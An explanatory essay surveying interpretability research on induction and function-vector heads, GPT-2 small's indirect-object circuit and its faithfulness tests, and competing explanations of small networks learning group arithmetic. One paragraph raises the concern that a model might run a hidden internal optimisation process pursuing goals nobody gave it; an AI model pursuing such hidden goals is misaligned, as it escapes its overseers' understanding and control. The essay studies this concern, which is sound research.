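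Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To score a head for function vectors, they averaged its output over prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and patched in the average:

S_FV = f(shuffled prompt, with the head's output set to its average)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y],

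where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. This is activation patching with an average in place of a value from one run.

In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score. Removing the top 10% of a model's heads by induction score will therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

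Earlier ablations of induction heads seem to have removed function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without sparing function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap between the two ablations widened as models grew. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

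The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Although they evaluated the heads on tasks they had not used for scoring, we should still expect heads picked for their effect on few-shot learning to matter more for it. This difference in selection doesn't explain why the induction heads mattered so little.

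The order reversed on the loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap became less clear as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads, which does not fit well with the 2022 ablations. The methods differed, since Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with averages and removed many heads at once.

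In Yin and Steinhardt's snapshots of training, many function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. No head changes in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to a more capable mechanism. If so, a random-token test on a finished model would miss heads that began as induction heads and later changed. Some of the abstract heads from 2022, such as the one that sorted months and animals, may have been partway through this change, though nobody has shown this.

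### What held up

The circuit has held up best. Independent researchers found induction heads in other small models and in public ones such as GPT-2, and the heads clearly matter when a text repeats itself. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic token sequences, removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so deleting parts of a network does not by itself explain the damage.

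Induction heads have a narrower role in in-context learning than many readers thought. For small attention-only models, the 2022 result still holds on the 2022 measure. For large models, nobody has established that induction heads account for most in-context learning on either measure, and for few-shot learning the evidence is now against it. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the two measures were different and that the large-model evidence was correlational, but later papers did not always repeat these warnings. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, described induction heads as "assumed critical" to in-context learning because the two appear together, which was the argument most open to confounding. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) said they "are believed to be critical" and did not distinguish small models from large ones. Two years after those surveys,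 Barez and colleagues discuss induction heads in three case studies and limit the ablation evidence to attention-only models, but none of the three mentions function-vector heads.

Two groups used "in-context learning" for quantities that diverge when both are measured, so in Kuhn's terms the vocabulary failed before the experiments did. The repair still looks more like normal science than crisis. Yin and Steinhardt kept the induction head, the score and the ablation method, found the confound, and explained why earlier researchers had got a different answer.

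Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning partly because some researchers fear that a model could start running its own hidden optimisation process while reading a prompt, with goals nobody gave it. They reported no sign of this, and in small models in-context learning seemed to come from a copying rule. If few-shot learning in larger models depends on a mechanism that researchers understand less well, the copying rule offers little reassurance about the models people worry about.

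### Induction heads and new architectures

If researchers understand a mechanism, they should be able to build with it. The smeared key was a small, successful test of this. The team worked out what a one-layer model lacked and added it, and the model gained the ability they had predicted.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a family of language models that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending back to every earlier token. He names two, H3 and BASED, in reply to people who say that interpretability never improves anything. This is a good reply if the history is right, but he gives no figures and does not say how much of the improvement came from the finding. A designer might also need to know only the behaviour, which is looking up what followed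 a token last time, and could test a new architecture for it without knowing anything about keys, queries or eigenvalues.

Better architectures also advance capability, which isn't what alignment researchers are after. In the same essay, Potts, who is optimistic about the field, writes that he still has no safety success story to point to. The nearest link from induction heads to safety is indirect. Barez and colleagues describe the smeared key as the precursor of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns about chosen concepts to designated parts of the network, where developers can later switch it off. Gradient routing uses the 2022 experiment's idea that a change to training or architecture can determine where a mechanism forms, but it does not depend on the induction circuit itself.

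## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Random tokens isolate induction heads, but a model may use many of its parts at once to process an ordinary sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

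The team generated prompts from 15 templates, filled with random first names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, and its average probability was 49%.

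### Tracing the answer backwards

Ordinary activation patching recomputes everything after the patched head, so the score mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. It changes only what one head sends to one chosen destination, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head. They paired each prompt with a version containing three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and nothing marks one as the right answer.

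1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give one head its output from the three-name prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the destination.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value placed at the destination. Let everything after it recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.

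The team worked backwards from the logits. Patching three heads near the end of the model sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend from the last word, "to", mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

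Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four earlier heads affect the name movers' queries, and when the team patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the sentence's subject. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John", where other heads have already recorded that the name is a repeat.

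| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and supply a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Move that signal to "to", which turns the name movers away from "John" |
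| Name mover | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads might be passing on the name "John", or the place where the first "John" stands. The team built prompts in which the two came apart, for example by swapping the names in the first clause, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts. The results roughly fitted

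logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T.

P is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. T works the same way for the name signal, but is 0 when the name is unrelated. With both signals intact, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, and the team measured 3.55. Reversing only the position signal gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, against a measured −0.99, so the model now ranks "John" higher. The heads' effect comes mostly from marking a position to avoid, and less from the name there.

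On random tokens, an induction head would raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John", but in this circuit its output unexpectedly serves as a pointer to the first "John" itself. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce the pointer. They also did not explain the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

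### Three criteria for a circuit

To check their circuit, the team mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but had three different names. This removes information about which names appeared and which one was repeated, but keeps the grammar and the fact that a name comes next.

F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C run in this way, and F(M) is that of the whole model. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires F(C) to be close to F(M). F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

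Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit did better. The team built a naive version with half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1. Perhaps its omissions cancelled out, since leaving out the negative heads raises the score while leaving out helpful ones lowers it.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms and either one suffices. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful, yet removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit helpless while the model carries on. So for every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

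|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The score stayed small when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, and the naive circuit did worse on both. Then the team searched for the most damaging subsets, adding one head at a time. That search produced scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The naive circuit did about as badly. The damaging subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

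The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that removing the head after that set changes the score. For example, after the other three induction heads were removed, removing the last one cut the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, but the threshold was very low, a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. For two of the backup heads, the change was 0.04.

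Wang and colleagues also used their account of the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model avoids repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should lead it to the wrong name. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary just before the one in which John hands something over, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This matched their prediction, though they conceded that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

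### What others built on it

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the most studied circuit in any language model. It is still a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. The paper puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at about 80%. This differs from the earlier result by Wang's team, probably because they asked only which of the two names the model preferred. Even so, it is hard to find a better example in interpretability of what Kuhn meant by an exemplar.

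The original study had taken a great deal of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several circuit studies followed the same steps: choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score; decide how finely to divide the network; then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full network G and works from the output back to the input. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and checks how much further the trimmed network's predictions drift from those of G. It deletes the connection for good if

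D_KL(G ‖ H′) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where H is the network trimmed so far, H′ is H without the connection, τ is a threshold the researcher sets, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In one run on the IOI task, ACDC took eight minutes on a single GPU and kept nine heads, all among Wang's 26. It missed the negative name movers but found them with a much lower threshold, along with a number of heads outside Wang's circuit. When Conmy and colleagues had the algorithm maximise the logit difference instead, no threshold recovered the negative heads, which is unsurprising because removing them raises that difference. Some of the trimmed networks reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model, so they clearly do not explain what GPT-2 small does.

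Conmy and colleagues judged the algorithms by how well they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. They also warned that those circuits probably contained unnecessary connections and lacked important ones, so an algorithm could score lower for correctly omitting or including a connection.

Another worry is that a circuit for one sentence pattern explains only that pattern. If a model used a different circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found the IOI circuit again, with small differences, in the larger GPT-2 medium. They then studied a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour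 of one of them.

The IOI and colour tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads. Most of the heads that copy the right name also copy the right colour. The main difference was in how the model directs these heads. In the IOI task the S-inhibition heads mark what to ignore, while in the colour task three other heads pass along which object the question is about. The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly worked against the right answer. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the network behaved as it does in the IOI task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

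I find this the most impressive result from the IOI circuit, because the researchers used a diagram of one task to work out how to repair another. But two tasks need not share heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with a published circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, and found essentially no overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on altered prompts in 2024 and found that the model reused it with extra input connections. The paper adds that neither reuse nor its failure should be assumed in a new setting.

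*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) argues that circuit findings hold up as a model trains and in larger models. Merullo's replication supports the claim about larger models, but only for GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where one head behaved differently. Wang's team had suggested that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions by lowering the score of every name. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model answer correctly.

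### How the score depends on the test

The 87% came from one procedure, and Miller and colleagues checked what happens when its details change. Researchers must decide whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what value to substitute, whether to substitute it at every token or only at some, and whether to break a working run or repair a broken one. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination of these choices.

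Wang's circuit is a set of connections between heads, but Wang's test ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The score fell when they substituted activations from a single three-name prompt, rather than an average over several as Wang had, and when they ablated at every token position. It rose when they computed the averages from more prompts. Across the variants, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

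The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. For example, if the full model had logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit had 3.0 and 1.0, Wang's method would average first and then divide, giving 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first would give 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real data, and also found that scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

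Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct procedure, so some of this may not be measurement error. Their best evidence comes from tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program. One of these computes, at each position, what share of the characters so far were "x", which depends on the position in the text. Position information is the same for every input of a given length, so replacing it with the value from another input of that length changes nothing, and the connection that carries it looks irrelevant. Replacing it with zero breaks the model. Both results are correct, but the first test measures whether the connection carries information that varies between inputs, while the second measures whether the model needs that information at all.

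The IOI circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over three-name prompts preserves whatever makes the model output a name at all, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to do both. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows exactly how the team computed it. Circuit research in 2024 fell short of Kuhn's standard for shared tools. Miller and colleagues responded as one would hope, by publishing the variations in method and releasing AutoCircuit, a software library for running them.

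### Backup heads and misleading patches

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed anything. When they knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup name movers, which had contributed little before, were now copying the name, and one of the negative heads had begun to help. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang's team guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

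Self-repair weakens any argument of the form "we removed this part and nothing happened, so the part doesn't matter". The intact model relied on the name movers, and knocking them out showed what a damaged model does instead. The label "backup name mover" is also imprecise. Wang's team chose the eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off, and only four of them closely resemble name movers, while another attends mostly to the wrong name.

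Shi and colleagues tried to put the checks on a more formal footing by treating a circuit as a hypothesis that an experiment can reject. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, draw on that work to explain why high patching scores for each part do not make a circuit well defined. They give a stricter form of minimality:

F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C) for every part k in C.

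Here F_D measures the mismatch between model and circuit on a set of prompts D, so removing any single part of the circuit must make the match worse. Wang's version let the team remove any other heads first. A backup head could easily pass Wang's test and fail this one, since its contribution may only show once the heads it backs up are gone. The stricter test still has the problem Miller and colleagues raised, that F_D depends on the ablation method. It also cannot rule out that a rival explanation would pass.

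Patching can mislead more subtly when researchers replace only part of an activation. For example, they might patch only the direction in a head's output that seems to encode the position of the repeated name. In a 2023 paper on subspace patching, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that can result.

A made-up activation with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is 1 when the repeated name came first and −1 when it came second, but no later part of the network reads it. The second coordinate is 0 on every normal prompt, though later parts would respond if it changed. The two possible activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Now patch only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the second activation into the first:

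(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

Patching along the diagonal direction sets the second coordinate to −1, a value it never takes when the model runs normally. This switches on a dormant pathway and changes the model's answer, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model stores the position along that direction. Patching the whole activation gives (−1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, because the model was not using this activation at all. Patching whole activations as well as directions can catch this illusion with little extra compute.

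### Simpler circuits in models built to be simple

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on the project and argues for aiming to understand networks fully, compares the results with the IOI circuit. The 26 heads in Wang's circuit have 64 internal channels each, or 1,664 in all, and the MLPs remain unexplained. According to Gao, the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

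The sparse circuits also passed a harder test. Gao's team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, whereas Wang had averaged over prompts of the same form. An average over general text does not preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit has to supply it. Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, and that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests the field has devised.

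The obvious objection is that nobody has explained GPT-2 small this way. The team trained new models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training under interpretability by design. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that the method could extend to existing models, for instance by training a sparse model whose internal representations match those of an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs. If that works, the objection mostly goes away. Until then, the sparse circuits show that a transformer can do tasks like this simply, but not that GPT-2 small does.

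Some of the mess in Wang's diagram may come from GPT-2 small itself. One commenter on Gao's post is now less hopeful that good heuristic arguments, short of proof, could make human answers about a network much more reliable, and named self-repair and negative heads as reasons this is hard in practice. A model trained to have few connections may have less room for either, which would make it easier to explain but less like the models people use.

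## Rival explanations of networks that learn group multiplication

Nobody knows in advance how GPT-2 small should pick out an indirect object, so there is no correct answer to check Wang's circuit against. Some researchers therefore study small networks that learn arithmetic. The task has a complete mathematical description, a computer can run the network on every possible input, and researchers can study its few hundred neurons one by one. Even so, three teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and published three different explanations.

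### Addition on a circle

The dispute grew out of earlier work on addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training. It soon got those right but failed on the rest for thousands more passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, it learned to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

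The network had learned to put the numbers on a circle. It turns a number a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The logit for each possible answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, so that each step is 72 degrees:

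1. The number 3 becomes (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 becomes (0.309, −0.951).
2. The two formulas give (−0.809, 0.588) for the sum, which is the point for 2.
3. The logits for the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1.00, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a logit of −0.99. Nanda's main network added up the logits from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Only the right answer scored high at all five, so it had the highest total.

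Five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the real logits with those cosines lowered the loss on unseen sums. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits hurt performance badly, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies to the output, the network did worse than random guessing. Tests of the IOI circuit gave much weaker results.

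Because Nanda's team knew which frequencies the finished network used, it could look for them in earlier snapshots. The network first memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular method gradually replaced memorisation on those sums, with no visible change in accuracy. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only when a training penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. As with induction heads, a sudden change in behaviour came from a mechanism that had been developing gradually. The team could not predict when the jump would come, and its measurements work only for this task.

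### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that whether a small transformer adds by rotation depends on details of its design. They trained networks to add modulo 59. One, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the method above, which they called the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to be the same for every input. This network also put the numbers on a circle and got every sum right, but it used a different method.

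The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention can do that. The second network instead averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. So the network only needs to find which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence the name pizza. ReLU neurons can do this with absolute values. The resulting logit is

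|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Modulo 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 equal 2. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are farther apart on the circle, so their midpoint is nearer the centre. When two points are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre and the pizza algorithm fails. Pizza networks compensate by running the algorithm at several frequencies.

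This difference gave Zhong and colleagues a test, because the pizza algorithm's logit for the correct answer depends on a − b and the clock's does not. When they isolated one circle in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have attributed the remaining quarter to noise.

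Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by gradually increasing attention, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks fit neither algorithm. Among transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The team left the others mostly unexplained, so the two algorithms cover a minority of the networks that solved the task.

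Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on how much detail one counts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. The example with frequencies 14 and 35 works in a similar way, since each frequency leaves a few candidates and only one candidate fits all the frequencies. If this is right, the networks learn the same abstract algorithm but carry it out differently, which is again weak universality.

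Theorists have also begun to derive such results from the mathematics of training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), they work out what a network outputs once it uses all the frequencies equally. For addition, the score of an answer c is approximately proportional to

2 · 1(c = a+b) + 1(c = 2a) + 1(c = 2b) + constant,

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. The right answer wins, but there are "ghost" peaks at double each input. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, these fall at 1 and 3. The ghosts look like the pizza's weakness in another form. If one replaces the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| with its square and expands the product, the terms for 2a and 2b appear with exactly half the weight of the term for a + b.

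### Chughtai's representations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where "multiplying" two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* to test whether networks trained on related tasks learn related solutions.

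Their main network had a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons. It takes two group elements x and y and gives every possible product z the logit

f(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σ_i u_i(z) · ReLU(l_i(x) + r_i(y)),

where l_i, r_i and u_i are tables of learned numbers for neuron i.

Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks with representation theory. A representation assigns each group element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to Nanda's. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

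1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

In the standard representation of S₅, the trace is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus one. If c is the right answer, applying ab and then undoing c leaves all five objects in place, and the trace is 4. If c is wrong by one swap, three objects stay in place and the trace is 2.

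The team found evidence of only two representations in the network's logits, the standard one and the simpler sign representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Together they explained 85% of the variance. The lookup tables for inputs and outputs contained the same two representations and little else. The team could reconstruct the matrices ρ(ab) almost perfectly from the neurons' activations. When it deleted the part of the activations that encoded the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

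"A Toy Model of Universality" repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures. All the networks fitted the algorithm, but which representations they learned, and how many, varied with the random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues counted this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Their evidence was weakest for the second step. In the neurons that handled the standard representation, 11% of the variance matched ρ(ab), while 77% matched the separate inputs ρ(a) and ρ(b). The team showed that the network relied on the 11% but did not show how a layer of ReLUs multiplies the matrices for S₅.

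### Stander's cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up for S₅ and for S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and disagreed with the earlier explanation. They inspected weights and activations until a histogram showed that one neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) by one fixed element. For example, the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S₅, and one of its cosets consists of all the rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5.

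Suppose a neuron checks whether the product of two rearrangements sends object 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some position m, and the second moves whatever is in some position n to position 5. The product sends object 1 to position 5 exactly when m = n. Suppose also that the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and that the neuron subtracts the value of m from the value of n.

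- If m and n are both position 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays silent.
- If n is position 2 and m is position 5, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6 and the neuron fires, which rules out every product that sends object 1 to position 5.
- If n is position 2 and m is position 1, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the neuron misses the mismatch. A partner neuron with the signs reversed catches it.

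There are 25 checks of this kind, and together they identify any rearrangement of five objects.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and searched all the subgroups (156 in S₅) for the one that best fitted each neuron. More than 99% of the neurons showed some coset pattern, most of them an almost perfect one. Deleting the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The team then predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons would destroy accuracy but reversing both would do no harm, and both predictions held. They also predicted that replacing every ReLU with an absolute value, which fires for mismatches in either direction, would help, and it lowered the loss. The team thought this last result would be very strange if Chughtai's account were right.

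They could not find the matrix lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. Most of Chughtai's other evidence fitted their account too, and the example above shows why. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place is the number of cosets they share, and it is always one more than the trace of the standard representation. If they agree on three objects, for example, the trace is 2. So nobody can tell the two algorithms apart by looking at the logits. Reconstructing ρ(ab) from the activations does not settle the matter either, because a researcher can compute the matrix from any layer with enough information about ab, whichever algorithm the network uses.

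Stander and colleagues had the full set of inputs, a small model and a century of mathematics to draw on, and still wrote that "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions."

### Wu's unified account and its proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each earlier team had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how they fit together. The missing structure is a finite set of vectors, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, that the representation only shuffles. For S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, these vectors are the four corners of a tetrahedron, because each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron onto itself. For S₅, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

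Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all the neurons in one circuit share a fixed direction a. Summed over all pairs, the neurons compute, up to a scale,

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′).

Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the set, one can relabel the vectors and get

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(g)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)), with g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

So the logit depends only on g, which is the identity exactly when z is the right answer. The case of S₅ illustrates why the right answer scores highest. If the vectors have length 1, any two different ones have a dot product of −¼. Pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing because their ReLU value is zero. If g is the identity, every other pair adds a quarter of its ReLU value. Any other g moves some b′ onto a different b, so the dot product for that pair becomes 1 and the pair subtracts its full ReLU value.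 The wrong answer therefore scores lower, unless a has the same dot product with b and b′ in every such pair, which makes all the subtracted values zero.

Both earlier accounts follow from this one. A neuron built from a ρ-set uses a single representation, as Chughtai's team observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander's team observed. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any table of numbers with both properties must come from a ρ-set. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai's team had left open why networks learn the standard one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues' account explains the difference. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other.

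To verify the account, the team turned it into a compact proof, using a method that team member Jason Gross had developed with others. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation can lower this guaranteed accuracy but cannot raise it above the network's actual accuracy.

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
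2. It measures the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Because of the symmetry, the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, it computes an upper limit on how far the real logits could stray from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

If the margin were 10 and the limit 6, the real network would have to be right on that input. If the limit were 12, the network might still be right, but the program could not guarantee it. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if the program is faster than that.

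On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The average guarantee was 50.4%. A program built on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, although the networks' true accuracy was essentially perfect.

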